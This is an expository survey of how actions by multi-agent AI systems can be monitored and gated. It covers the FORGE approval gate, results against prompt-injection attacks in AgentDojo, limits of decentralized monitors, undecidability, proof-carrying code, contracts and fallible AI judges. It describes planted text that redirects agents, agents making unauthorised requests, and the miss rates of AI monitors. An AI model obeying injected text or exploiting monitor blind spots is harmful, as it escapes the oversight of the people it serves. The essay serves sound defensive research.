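The main multi-agent test used MALADE, a system in which five specialised agents assess whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. One agent retrieves drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The policy required this agent to get approval before doing so, and to get it again whenever another agent gave it a new job.

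Palumbo and colleagues ran the agents on three medical questions, five times each. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests for labels, with at least one in every run, whereas no unauthorised request took effect with FORGE. All 15 final answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE increased the average time per run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because blocked agents had to obtain approval and try again.

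This shows that the gate can enforce a rule across a chain of delegation without stopping the work. But it was an easy test of whether agents can recover from a refusal, because each refusal came with instructions to keep calling a specific tool until they got approval.

AgentDojo tests a single agent on tasks involving banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The data the agent reads contains planted text meant to redirect it. Palumbo and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times for each defence. All the defences in the table also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

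| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, origin of each detail | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

For the second defence, a language model chose the permitted tools based on the user's request. The third refuses any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted. The fourth checks whether the user asked for this kind of action and where details such as the recipient's address came from. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, for example, the gate identifies that file from the file listing.

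Checking individual details nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with little change in security. The completion rate on ordinary tasks was still about 21 percentage points lower than with repeating the request alone. The list of permitted tools lowered the rate by only half as much, but let through more than three times as many attacks.

AgentDojo also counts some blocked attempts as successful attacks. Without these, the attack success rates under the two FORGE policies fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. In all the remaining cases, the agent mentioned the attacker's hotel in its final answer to the user, which didn't pass through the gate.

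### Monitors that see only part of the system

FORGE collects events from all the agents in one graph. This may be impossible if the agents run on different machines or belong to different companies. Each monitor then has its own log, and the logs may not show which of two events came first.

Suppose robots must ask before entering a loading bay. One observer records requests and another records entries, and they have no common clock. If a robot asks once and enters once, the first observer records one request and the second records one entry, whichever happened first. Even if the observers pool their records, they can't tell whether the robot broke the rule.

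Tripakis, in *Decentralized Observation Problems*, surveyed this kind of problem in 2005. Let L be the set of all runs that the system can produce and K the set of legal ones. Each observer i sees Pᵢ(ρ), which is the run ρ with every event that i can't see removed. The legal runs are jointly observable if there is a function f such that, for every run ρ in L,

ρ is in K if and only if f(P₁(ρ), …, Pₙ(ρ)) = 1.

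This fails exactly when some legal run and some illegal run look the same to every observer. With one observer, an algorithm can check whether such a pair of runs exists if finite-state machines describe K and L. With two or more observers, no algorithm can check this for every such system.

The Post correspondence problem shows why. In this puzzle, you get a finite set of tiles, each with one word on top and another below. The goal is to lay out one or more tiles in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom words spell the same text. Suppose tile 1 has "a" above "ab", and tile 2 has "bb" above "b". Placing tile 1 before tile 2 gives "abb" in both rows. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, because tiles can encode the steps of any program so that a solution exists exactly when the program stops.

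Suppose a system secretly chooses the top or the bottom row and then picks tiles one at a time. It shows each tile's number to the first observer and types the tile's word from the chosen row to the second. The run is legal if the system chose the top row. A legal run and an illegal run look the same to both observers exactly when they use the same sequence of tiles and produce the same text, which is a solution to the puzzle. Anyone who could always determine whether the two observers suffice could therefore determine whether any given puzzle has a solution. A single observer who saw the numbers and letters in order could tell the runs apart, since "1, a, 2, bb" is different from "1, ab, 2, b".

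The designer wants to know before the system runs whether the observers will ever be confused, and this question is undecidable because the halting problem is. The observers' own difficulty is missing information. At the loading bay, they don't know the order of two events, which no amount of computing power can recover but a shared clock could supply. The diagonal argument, by contrast, applies even to a checker that has all the relevant information, because Program A uses the checker's own answer to make it wrong.

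#### What can still be checked

*Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) describes a simpler arrangement in which each observer answers "legal", "illegal" or "don't know". No observer may give a wrong verdict, and on every run at least one must answer "legal" or "illegal". An algorithm can determine whether such observers exist, and if they do, finite-state machines can serve as the observers.

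This is a stronger requirement than joint observability. Suppose a correct server answers each request immediately, while a faulty one may then send extra answers. One observer counts requests and the other counts answers. Together they can detect a fault by comparing totals, but neither can detect it alone. If there is one request and two answers, the first observer's count matches a correct run with one answer, and the second's matches a correct run with two requests. The observers also cannot make this comparison with any fixed amount of memory, because the totals have no upper limit.

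Decidability also depends on how the observers' answers are combined. In *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, Yin (2026) considers two observers that each send one bit to a centre, which reports "legal" only if the bits differ. No algorithm can decide, for every system, whether the observers can choose their bits so that the centre's report is always correct. The question is decidable if the centre instead raises an alarm whenever either observer does, which is also the more natural way to use several monitors.

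Cabasino, Giua and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates when the observers must synchronise to detect an illegal sequence immediately.

Logs may also begin late or end early. *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check such logs after the conversation. If B's log shows that B received a message but A's log ended before A sent it, the method can simulate the missing step. It fills gaps with steps that fit a correct conversation, so passing the check shows only that the logs could belong to one, and the missing parts may still have contained a violation.

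### When monitors may crash

Pooling records can also fail because a monitor can't tell whether another monitor that has gone silent has crashed or is only slow. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, studied monitors that share their information without ever waiting for each other. Each monitor gives one opinion, and the opinions together determine whether the verdict is "legal" or "illegal".

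One of their examples is a system whose servers must acknowledge every request. The collected reports are legal if the requests that the monitors know about match the acknowledgements that they know about. Suppose four monitors report in turn:

1. Monitor 1 has seen nothing, so the reports are legal.
2. Monitor 2 has seen request 1, so they become illegal.
3. Monitor 3 has seen an acknowledgement of request 1, so they become legal again.
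4. Monitor 4 has seen request 2, so they become illegal.

Monitor 2 may have to give its opinion before monitor 3 reports. If the only opinions are "fine" and "violation", and a single "violation" triggers the alarm, monitor 3 can't cancel an alarm raised by monitor 2. A third opinion, such as "resolved", would let monitor 3 cancel it, but monitor 4 may then need a way to override "resolved".

The alternation number of a property is the length of the longest sequence in which each new set of reports extends the last and the verdict changes every time. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that for every k from 1 to n, there is a property with alternation number k for which n monitors need at least k different opinions. They also construct monitors that need at most k + 1. The lower bound applies however one interprets the opinions, so counting votes doesn't avoid it. A later article, *A lower bound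 on the number of opinions needed*, closes the gap between the two bounds.

Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues study properties written in temporal logic, a standard language for describing how events unfold over time. In *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, they show that 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 different verdicts are enough to consistently monitor a formula with alternation number k, where the brackets mean rounding up. A formula with alternation number 4 therefore needs at most eight verdicts.

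The problem is again missing information. Each monitor must give its opinion before it knows what the other monitors have seen, and no agent in the proof reads or reacts to these opinions. If the monitors never crashed, they could wait for every report and then give a simple yes or no.

### Why one run can't show that a secret is safe

Even a monitor that sees every event in the right order cannot check some properties, such as "A learns nothing secret from B".

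Suppose B knows whether the company has cancelled a contract and must keep this secret. A asks, "Can we meet on Friday?", and B replies "yes". One possible version of B always says yes, while another says yes only if the contract still stands. On a day when the contract stands, both versions produce the same trace, including the recorded value of the secret. A learns nothing about the contract from the first version, but anyone who knows how the second one works can infer that the contract stands. A monitor that sees only this trace has to give both versions the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

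Settling the question requires comparing runs. If B is deterministic, A learns nothing secret when any two runs with the same public inputs look the same to A, whatever the secrets are. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A hyperproperty classifies whole sets of runs as acceptable or unacceptable, rather than individual runs as an ordinary property does, so it applies to the system that produces the runs.

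Replaying B with a different secret but the same public inputs can reveal a leak. If B's answer changes, A can learn something about the secret. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out a leak, because another secret might still change it. One could test every case if there were only finitely many secrets and public inputs, but a monitor watching a single live conversation has no record of how B would have answered in the other cases.

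Statements about what agents can do have a similar structure. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) considers whether a group of agents has a strategy that achieves a goal whatever the other agents do. One run that achieves the goal proves that all the agents together can achieve it. From one run that fails, Ferrando and Malvone infer that the agents can't achieve the goal without cooperating. This inference is too strong, because the agents may have had a good strategy and not used it. One failure shows only that the agents can act in a way that doesn't achieve the goal.

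#### What tracking dependencies gives instead

Like Tether, FORGE can instead enforce a stricter rule that B may send A nothing that depends on a secret. This works if FORGE records every dependency. Once B has read the contract file, the gate blocks the reply "yes" from both versions of B because it can't distinguish them. This prevents the second version's leak but also blocks the first version's harmless reply.

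People often want to release part of a secret. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that they split into four agents with separate memories. The agent that deals with a manager asks the private agent whether its owner, Alex, is free this week. The first reply mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with Alex's parents and stress over a failed client pitch. A rule that uses a language model to look for such reasons blocks this reply. The second reply gives only the times when Alex is free or busy, and FORGE delivers it.

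The second reply still depends on the secret, since Alex might have been free on Tuesday without the doctor's appointment. The policy is meant to let the manager learn this much. Palumbo and colleagues say their design provides "noninterference", which usually means that secrets don't affect what others observe. They use it to mean that a query leaves the private agent's files and memory unchanged, which doesn't limit what the manager learns from the answer.

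Even the strict rule doesn't stop every leak, because silence can carry information. Suppose B writes to A only when the company cancels a contract, and A knows this. On a day without a message, A learns that the contract still stands, but the gate has nothing to block. To close this channel, B would have to send the same message at the same times whether or not the company had cancelled the contract.

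## Restricting which agents may take part

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's theorem requires a checker to be right about every valid program. But whoever runs a group of robots can often decide which programs may join, and then the checker only has to be right about those. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann end their 2021 report by advising people who want to verify legal or ethical behaviour in practice to either avoid having to know non-trivial properties or "limit the extent of the programs that are allowed".

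A small restriction on which robots may join is enough to make a correct checker possible at the junction. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann expect an application to describe its exceptional situations by a finite number of representative examples. Suppose the group admits only robots that choose their messages for these situations from a fixed table, with one row per example. A robot's table might have "go left" in the row for the junction. The checker can always predict the message correctly by reading that row. Program A can't join, because it calculates its message from the checker's answer. To apply this rule, the group only has to check that a robot uses such a table, so it doesn't need a way to identify program A or any other troublesome program.

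This restriction makes robots less flexible. A robot with a table can't adapt its advice to the program or state of the robot it is advising, so it gives an ambulance the same directions as other vehicles unless the table has a separate row for ambulances.

The group could also restrict the messages. If "go left" is the only message anyone can send to a robot at the junction, "legal" becomes a trivial property there.

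### Building agents from approved parts

In their 2022 follow-up, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call for "correctness by construction", which means establishing a property while building a system instead of verifying it afterwards. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why undecidability does not prevent this. A designer starts with a finite set of components that provably have the property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Everything built from these components using these operations also has the property.

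For example, a robot following an empty table never sends an illegal message, and adding a row with a legal message doesn't change that. Infinitely many tables can be built this way, and nobody has to analyse a finished one to know that it is safe.

Melo and colleagues also consider neural networks. An ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and one could in principle run the network on each and have a "judge" function accept or reject the output. This is impractical, because even a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 bits, which gives 2^4096 possible inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the network produces it, and replacing any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts.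 This is a gate, and it works for any system that always stops. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

Agents complicate this because they run in loops. A language model that stops after a fixed number of words always halts, but an agent calls the model repeatedly and may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose requiring agents to halt too, for example by using a counter that forces them into a final state after a set number of steps.

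Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a utility function in which the cost of continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than the counter, which is outside the model and stops the agent whatever the model computes. The utility function stops the agent only if the agent actually maximises it, and whether a system pursues the goal it was given is the question they wanted to make answerable.

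Melo and colleagues claim that if an autonomous system is guaranteed to halt, its other non-trivial properties become decidable. This claim holds only if the length of the input is also limited. The railway switch software always halted, but its safety was still undecidable because its inputs could have any length.

The networks that Melo and colleagues describe have such a limit. So does an agent that must stop after k steps and reads at most L bits at each step, because it can receive at most 2^(kL) different sequences of inputs. Halting makes alignment something that a finite computation could check but, as Melo and colleagues say, it doesn't make a system aligned.

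### Programs that carry their own proofs

Proof-carrying code lets a gatekeeper accept a program without knowing how it was built. The gatekeeper publishes a formal rule, and the program's author submits the program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. A small proof checker checks each step of the proof, and the gatekeeper runs the program only if every step is valid. Finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it is usually quick. The gatekeeper has to trust the rule, the proof checker and the machine that runs the program, but not the author.

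Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, trace the idea to George Necula's 1998 thesis and propose a much wider use for it. They want computer chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines to run only programs that come with a proof of safety. They argue that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, so people could safely use programs from a system they don't trust, as long as they check the proofs.

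They divide the work into four steps:

1. discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires;
2. write a specification of what the program must and must not do;
3. write a program that meets the specification;
4. prove that it does.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they thought the hard steps were writing the program and proving it correct, and they expected AI to take over both.

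*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system that divides the work similarly. Language-model agents propose a contract for each function in a program, stating what the function may assume and what it must deliver. A conventional model checker then tests whether the code fulfils these contracts. BMC-Agent found bugs in real device drivers that were too large for the model checker to analyse as a whole. Passing the check is weaker evidence than a full proof, because this kind of model checker examines runs only up to a fixed bound.

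A valid proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. *Grading the Graders* (Yajie Yin, 2026) discusses a method that checks a language model's reasoning with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Lean checks each proof reliably, but a language model writes the statements to be proved, so Lean may confirm a statement that isn't what the user meant. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that nobody yet knows how to formalise requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct". They suggest starting with requirements that are easier to state, such as "nobody gains access to this computer without valid credentials".

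They also expect that people will generally not deploy neural networks in this way, because a language model's inner workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover algorithms and proofs, but the deployed programs would be conventional code. This seriously limits the method's use with today's agents, because a language model usually chooses their actions. A gatekeeper could demand proofs for the programs such an agent writes, or for particular actions it recommends, but probably not for the agent as a whole.

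### Which requirements evidence can certify

Even an author with unlimited time and skill can't always supply a proof. Pérez-Acle asks for which requirements every compliant program could have a certificate that a fixed procedure can check. The programs in this model can open a safe, publish values and return answers. The first theorem covers three requirements:

| Requirement | Can every violation have a certificate? | Can every compliant program have one? |
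|---|---|---|
| Safety: never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same values whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |

A certificate that a program opens the safe is the number of steps it takes to do so. The other results for safety and response follow from the programs described earlier, which simulate a machine M and break or keep the rule depending on whether M stops. The proof for confidentiality needs two new programs.

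**No set of certificates can cover every compliant program.** For any machine M, one can write a program that simulates M and publishes its secret if M stops. If M never stops, the program publishes nothing, whichever secret it has, so it complies. If every compliant program had a certificate, the certificates would confirm every M that never stops, which is impossible because the set of such machines is not confirmable.

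No set of certificates can cover every leak. For any program M, another program can be built that publishes "0" at once if its secret is 0. If its secret is 1, it simulates M and publishes "0" only if M stops. If M stops, the new program publishes "0" for either secret and so complies. If M never stops, it publishes "0" only when the secret is 0, which is a leak. Certificates for every leak would therefore again include one for every M that never stops, which is impossible.

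The argument about leaks assumes an observer who can't tell how long the program takes. Pérez-Acle notes that a different observer would change the result. For example, if the observer could see the exact step at which each value appears, the gatekeeper could run the program with both secrets side by side and would find any difference after finitely many steps. Every leak would then have a certificate, as every violation of safety does.

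#### The general rule

Pérez-Acle's second theorem covers all requirements about visible behaviour. Every compliant program can have a certificate if and only if some algorithm can generate a list of finite records such that a program complies exactly when its behaviour includes at least one of them. A record might be "on input 3, the program publishes 7 and then returns an answer". The list may be infinite, but each record covers finitely many events on finitely many inputs.

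A requirement can fail this test in two main ways.

**Further actions can break the rule.** Suppose program p complies, but program q, which does everything p does and then more, does not. We can build a program that behaves like p while it simulates M, and continues like q if M stops. This program complies exactly when M never stops, so some compliant programs can have no certificate. The rule "never open the safe" has this problem, because a program that has obeyed it so far can still open the safe later.

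**No finite amount of behaviour satisfies it.** Suppose p complies, but every program that shows only a finite part of p's behaviour violates the requirement. We can build a program that, on input n, simulates M for n steps, then does nothing if M has stopped and copies p otherwise. If M ever stops, the program acts on only finitely many inputs, so it shows only a finite part of p's behaviour and violates the requirement. If M never stops, the program behaves exactly like p and complies. "Answer every request" fails for this reason, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

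A quick way to apply the theorem is to imagine a program that never does anything visible. If this program complies and some other program doesn't, evidence can't certify every compliant program. Compare two versions of an audit rule for robot A:

- "If A sends a message, it must record an audit first." A robot that does nothing complies, so some compliant robots will have no certificate.
- "When A starts, it must record an audit, and do so before sending any message." A robot that does nothing violates this rule. A record of the audit shows that a robot complies, and nothing the robot does later can change that.

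Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements in the second form where possible. This helps with duties that an agent can complete once and for all, but it doesn't help much at the junction, where the important rules are prohibitions and a silent robot obeys all of them.

### Admission lists

The theorem rules out a checkable list of exactly the safe programs. A gatekeeper rarely needs one. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit from the larger set that it is permitted to admit. If O is the set of obligatory programs, P the set of permitted ones and A the set that the gatekeeper actually admits, the requirement is

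O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

An admission list, which Pérez-Acle calls a separator, is a checkable set A that contains every program in O and no forbidden program. It may include or leave out any of the other permitted programs.

A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this job if and only if some decidable set lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may keep programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. This is because, in each case, the admitted programs form a set of the required kind, and any such set can serve as the admission rule.

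The choice of obligatory programs is therefore what matters. Suppose they are the two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. The gatekeeper can recognise them by reading their code, and they satisfy all three of Pérez-Acle's requirements, since they never open the safe, publish nothing and answer every request. These programs are useless, but the same reasoning applies to robots with message tables, which could do useful work.

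If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, no admission list exists. Making many safe programs optional doesn't always help. Pérez-Acle imagines that every program comes in two versions, one marked mandatory and the other optional. Half of the safe versions are then optional, but an admission list would still have to contain the mandatory version of every safe program and of no unsafe one. Such a list would identify all the safe programs, which is impossible. Randomness doesn't help either, because a gatekeeper that makes random choices but must never admit a forbidden program can do no more than one that simply keeps some programs waiting.

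#### Two systems in use

Linux lets users load small eBPF programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could do serious damage. Before a program runs, a verifier tries to prove that it is safe and rejects it if the proof fails. The verifier therefore rejects some harmless programs, which developers have to rewrite in a form it can verify.

Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run shared programs, instead gives every transaction a limited supply of "gas". Each instruction uses some of it, and the program stops when the gas runs out. People can still write their programs however they like, but the limit replaces the question "will this program ever do X?" with "will it do X before the gas runs out?", which is decidable.

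#### How much a simple list excludes

Pérez-Acle measured the cost of some very simple lists by classifying every possible program in a small finite model. There are 2,744 models with three states and 5,153,632 with five. None of the lists ever admitted a forbidden model, but two of them excluded many permitted ones:

| Requirement | What the list admits | Permitted models admitted, three states | Permitted models admitted, five states |
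|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Models without any instruction to open the safe | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Confidentiality | Models that contain no instruction to publish | 35.3% | 10.9% |
| Response | Models without loops | 100% | 100% |

Of the 1,850 safe models with three states, the list admits about 1,330. The other 520 or so contain an instruction to open the safe but never reach that instruction. Larger models have more room for such unreachable instructions, which probably explains why the list admits a smaller share of the safe ones.

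These losses occur because the lists are crude, not because of undecidability. An algorithm that traced which instructions each model can reach would admit every safe model. The figures still show that a list that looks reasonable for small programs may become very restrictive as programs grow.

### The objection that real machines are finite

Every real computer has limited memory, so every question about its behaviour is decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it runs for 2^m steps without opening the safe or receiving new input, it must have returned to an earlier state. From then on it repeats itself, so it will never open the safe. One could therefore object that theorems about unlimited memory do not apply to real robots.

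The trouble is how long the check can take. The table assumes a checker that examines a billion steps per second.

| Memory, m | Steps, 2^m | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | about 10^18 | 37 years |
| 80 bits | about 10^24 | 38 million years |

Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that verification takes something like 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 steps is far too many for routine checks, and just ten bytes of memory can be in that many different states.

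#### Why a cleverer checker doesn't help

Pérez-Acle's time-budget theorem shows that no method faster than simulating every step is always right, even one that analyses the program's code.

Let T be the time budget, and suppose a checker can always tell whether a program will open the safe within T steps. We can write a program, d, that contains T and has access to its own code. Like Cohen's contradictory virus, d runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

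If the checker answers early, d still has time to act and make the answer wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take so long that d can't react before the budget runs out. d then fails to open the safe within T steps, and the checker can correctly say so. The checker therefore has to spend about T steps on d, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another.

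The program d is also very short. Only the number T in its code changes with the budget, and writing T in binary takes about log₂ T bits, or 40 bits for a budget of a trillion steps. Doubling the budget makes d one bit longer and doubles the time the checker needs.

Running a program in a sandbox for T steps, and blocking it if it tries to open the safe, also takes about T steps. So in the worst case, an infallible check before the program runs is no faster than running the program in the sandbox. A faster check must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. The eBPF verifier is fast enough to use because it can leave some programs undecided.

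#### What this shows about small memories

Pérez-Acle applies the theorem to finite machines by setting T = 2^m. The checker then takes about 2^m steps on some program whose code is about m bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle concludes that a finite check can still be infeasible.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the proof doesn't quite establish it for machines with m bits of memory. The program d has a short code, but it has to run the checker, which may take far more than m bits of memory. The theorem therefore applies to checkers that must handle every program with a budget of 2^m steps, including programs with much larger memories. A checker that only had to handle programs with m bits of memory might be faster. Proving that it must take exponential time would also require proving that some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm, which is a much deeper claim than this argument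 can support.

Pérez-Acle does prove a limit on memory for these small programs. A checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must use more than m − c bits, where c depends on the length of the checker's code. Otherwise, a program with m bits could run the checker and do the opposite of what it predicted. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's theorem also leaves room for a larger checker, since one too large for any robot to run can still be right about all robots.

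Melo and colleagues go further, claiming that verifying any finite computer would take a much larger one. Judging from simple simulation, this appears true of time, but it is not true of memory. A checker can simulate a program with m bits of memory while counting up to 2^m steps. The counter takes only about m more bits, so the checker needs roughly twice the program's memory, plus space for the program's code and its own.

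These limits don't make admission lists slow. The gatekeeper can reject d immediately because d isn't a message table, or isn't in whatever other form the list requires, without having to find out whether d would have opened the safe.

### When two admitted agents meet

Pérez-Acle's theorems apply to one program at a time. An interaction property depends on at least two programs, and a pair of agents can do harm even if each would be harmless alone.

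*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this in a simple model where each agent has a set of capabilities and rules describe how capabilities combine. Suppose reading the price list and emailing a supplier together make it possible to leak the list. A gatekeeper that examined agents separately would admit one that can only read the list and one that can only send email, because neither can leak it alone, but together they could. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about this problem for decades.

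Spera also argues that better design of the individual components can't solve the problem. This is too pessimistic if the gatekeeper knows the rules for combining capabilities. The gatekeeper can then use Spera's own algorithm, which quickly computes everything a group could reach with its combined capabilities, to exclude any group that could do harm. But this also excludes groups whose members would never do that harm.

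Checking combinations also becomes laborious. A list of 100 programs allows 5,050 pairs, counting those in which both agents run the same program, and 161,700 sets of three different programs. Every new program would have to be checked against all the others.

#### Contracts

An assume-guarantee contract avoids most of this work. It states what an agent may assume about the other agents and what it guarantees in return. The gatekeeper checks each agent against its own contract and checks once that the guarantees together imply the rule for the whole group. A new program that meets an existing contract can then join without a separate check against every other program.

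Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. Imagine two robots at opposite ends of a bridge that has room for one, where 1 means "enter" and 0 means "wait":

| | B waits | B enters |
|---|---|---|
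| **A waits** | safe | safe |
| **A enters** | safe | collision |

Suppose the gatekeeper admits only robots that are safe whatever the other robot does. Entering the bridge is dangerous if the other robot also enters, so both robots must always wait. This prevents collisions, but neither robot ever crosses.

If B guarantees that it will always wait, A can assume this and enter safely. If both robots need to cross and crossing takes one time step, A could guarantee to enter only at even steps and B only at odd steps. Each guarantee concerns one robot, and together they imply that the robots never enter at the same time.

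Contracts can be circular when each agent's promise depends on the other's. "A keeps its promise as long as B does, and B keeps its promise as long as A does" is also true if both break their promises, so it doesn't show that either promise will hold. Adalat and colleagues therefore check all the promises together. They translate each promise into a small state machine that detects the first breach, and combine these machines with a finite model of the environment. They then look for a set of permitted actions for each agent such that no combination of these actions leads to a breach.

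This makes the circular reasoning sound. No agent has broken a promise at the start. While that holds, no combination of permitted actions can break one at the next step, so no agent ever breaks one. The argument works because the promises are safety properties, and any breach of a safety property happens at a definite moment. It would fail for promises such as "A will reply once B has replied" and "B will reply once A has replied", because both agents could keep them without ever replying.

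At runtime, each agent may choose only from its own permitted actions. The agents don't need to communicate or understand the contract, because a local gate can block all other actions. Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments with cooperating agents. It requires a finite model of the environment, which is much easier to write for a warehouse than for a city street.

#### Contracts for language-model agents

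*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to the calls that a language-model agent makes to outside tools. In one example, a company's policy service supplies the maximum refund that the agent may authorise. The contract assumes that this limit is valid, and the agent guarantees that it will never exceed it. Suppose the service wrongly reports a limit of 500 euros instead of 50, and the agent refunds 400. The customer gets too much money, but the agent has not broken its contract, so the company knows that it has to fix the service.

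Nobody can prove in advance that a language model will keep such a guarantee, so a monitor has to check it while the agent runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for verifying systems of many agents from the properties of their parts. It lists contracts for language-model agents as an open challenge because the agents' outputs vary from run to run.

Contracts and admission lists also depend on being able to keep other agents out. A warehouse owner can refuse to switch on a robot that isn't on the list, and can recheck listed robots whenever their software changes. But an agent that reads a company's email receives messages from anyone who knows the address, including agents that nobody has checked and that haven't agreed to any contract.

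## Properties that need a fallible judge

"Ethical", one of the properties that motivated van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's theorem, is harder to check than "go right" at the junction, because a gate can read the exact message and still be unable to determine whether it is ethical. The same is true of "misleading". Suppose A tells B, "The left road is clear." The message is misleading if A knows that a tree has fallen across the road, and perhaps also if the road is clear but so muddy that B will get stuck. The gate has to rely on a judge, a person or an AI model, and both make mistakes.

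### Three obstacles to a universal verifier

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin gives three reasons why no verifier could be right about every property. Some questions are undecidable, such as whether a program will ever open a safe. Some depend on an open world, where no list of the relevant facts is ever complete. Others have no agreed answer.

A gate often avoids undecidability by judging a finished message, but the other two obstacles remain. A judge with no information about the left road can't determine whether it is clear, however much computing power it has. And people who know all the facts about A, B and the mud may still disagree about whether A misled B.

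A rule can sometimes settle part of an open-world question. Yin tried this with a program that computes the Alvarado score, which estimates the risk of appendicitis from eight findings. When a fictional patient's record lacked some findings, the program returned a range of 3 to 8 and reported that a firm diagnosis was not supported. The program applies the rule correctly to whatever the record contains, but the rule can still be wrong about the patient.

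Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann avoid the problem of disagreement by letting each observer decide what counts as ethical. A gate that sent every message to the observer for judgment would then always be right. An observer rarely has time to judge every message, so the gate uses a substitute, and the gate's error rate measures how often the substitute disagrees with the observer.

### The case for accepting mistakes

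Wiedermann and van Leeuwen asked whether one can be sure that robots will always act ethically. An engineer can instead ask how often a gate would let an unethical message through, and whether the alternatives are better. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends stating requirements for AI agents as probabilities, such as a less than 1% chance that an agent reads data without logging in first.

A person could replace the AI judge and approve each action, but people stop paying attention, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

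Anthropic also published a test with 1,053 paid testers. As Willison describes it, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request partway through a session. Hyrax reports that the testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the AI judge blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and using obvious dangers may have favored the AI judge, but the test shows that routine human approval can be a very weak safeguard.

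A judge can let a bad message through (a miss) or block a harmless one (a false alarm), and reducing one kind of error often increases the other. gu-log (2026) lists Anthropic's results for a two-stage judge. Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

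#### What the rates mean for 10,000 messages

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 messages are bad, and that the judge has a 5% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate.

| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad messages | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The gate stops 95 of the 100 bad messages, but about two-thirds of the messages it blocks are harmless because harmless messages are so much more common. If only 0.1% of messages were bad, fewer than one in twenty blocked messages would be bad, even with an equally accurate judge.

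A person could review only the 293 blocked messages, instead of all 10,000, and release the harmless ones. This wouldn't catch the five misses. Whether five misses are acceptable depends on the harm they do, so five rude emails may be tolerable but five leaked passwords would not be.

The chance of missing at least one bad message also grows with the number sent. If an agent sends 20 bad messages and the judge misses each one independently with probability 5%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

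### The best possible trade-off

The information available to a judge limits how few false alarms it can achieve at any given miss rate. Ray uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics to find this limit for gates. The best method ranks observations by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common an observation is among bad messages than among harmless ones. It blocks the observations with the highest ratios first.

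Suppose a judge gives each message one of three scores:

| Score | Share of bad messages | Share of harmless messages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 2% | 40 |
| Medium | 15% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Low | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

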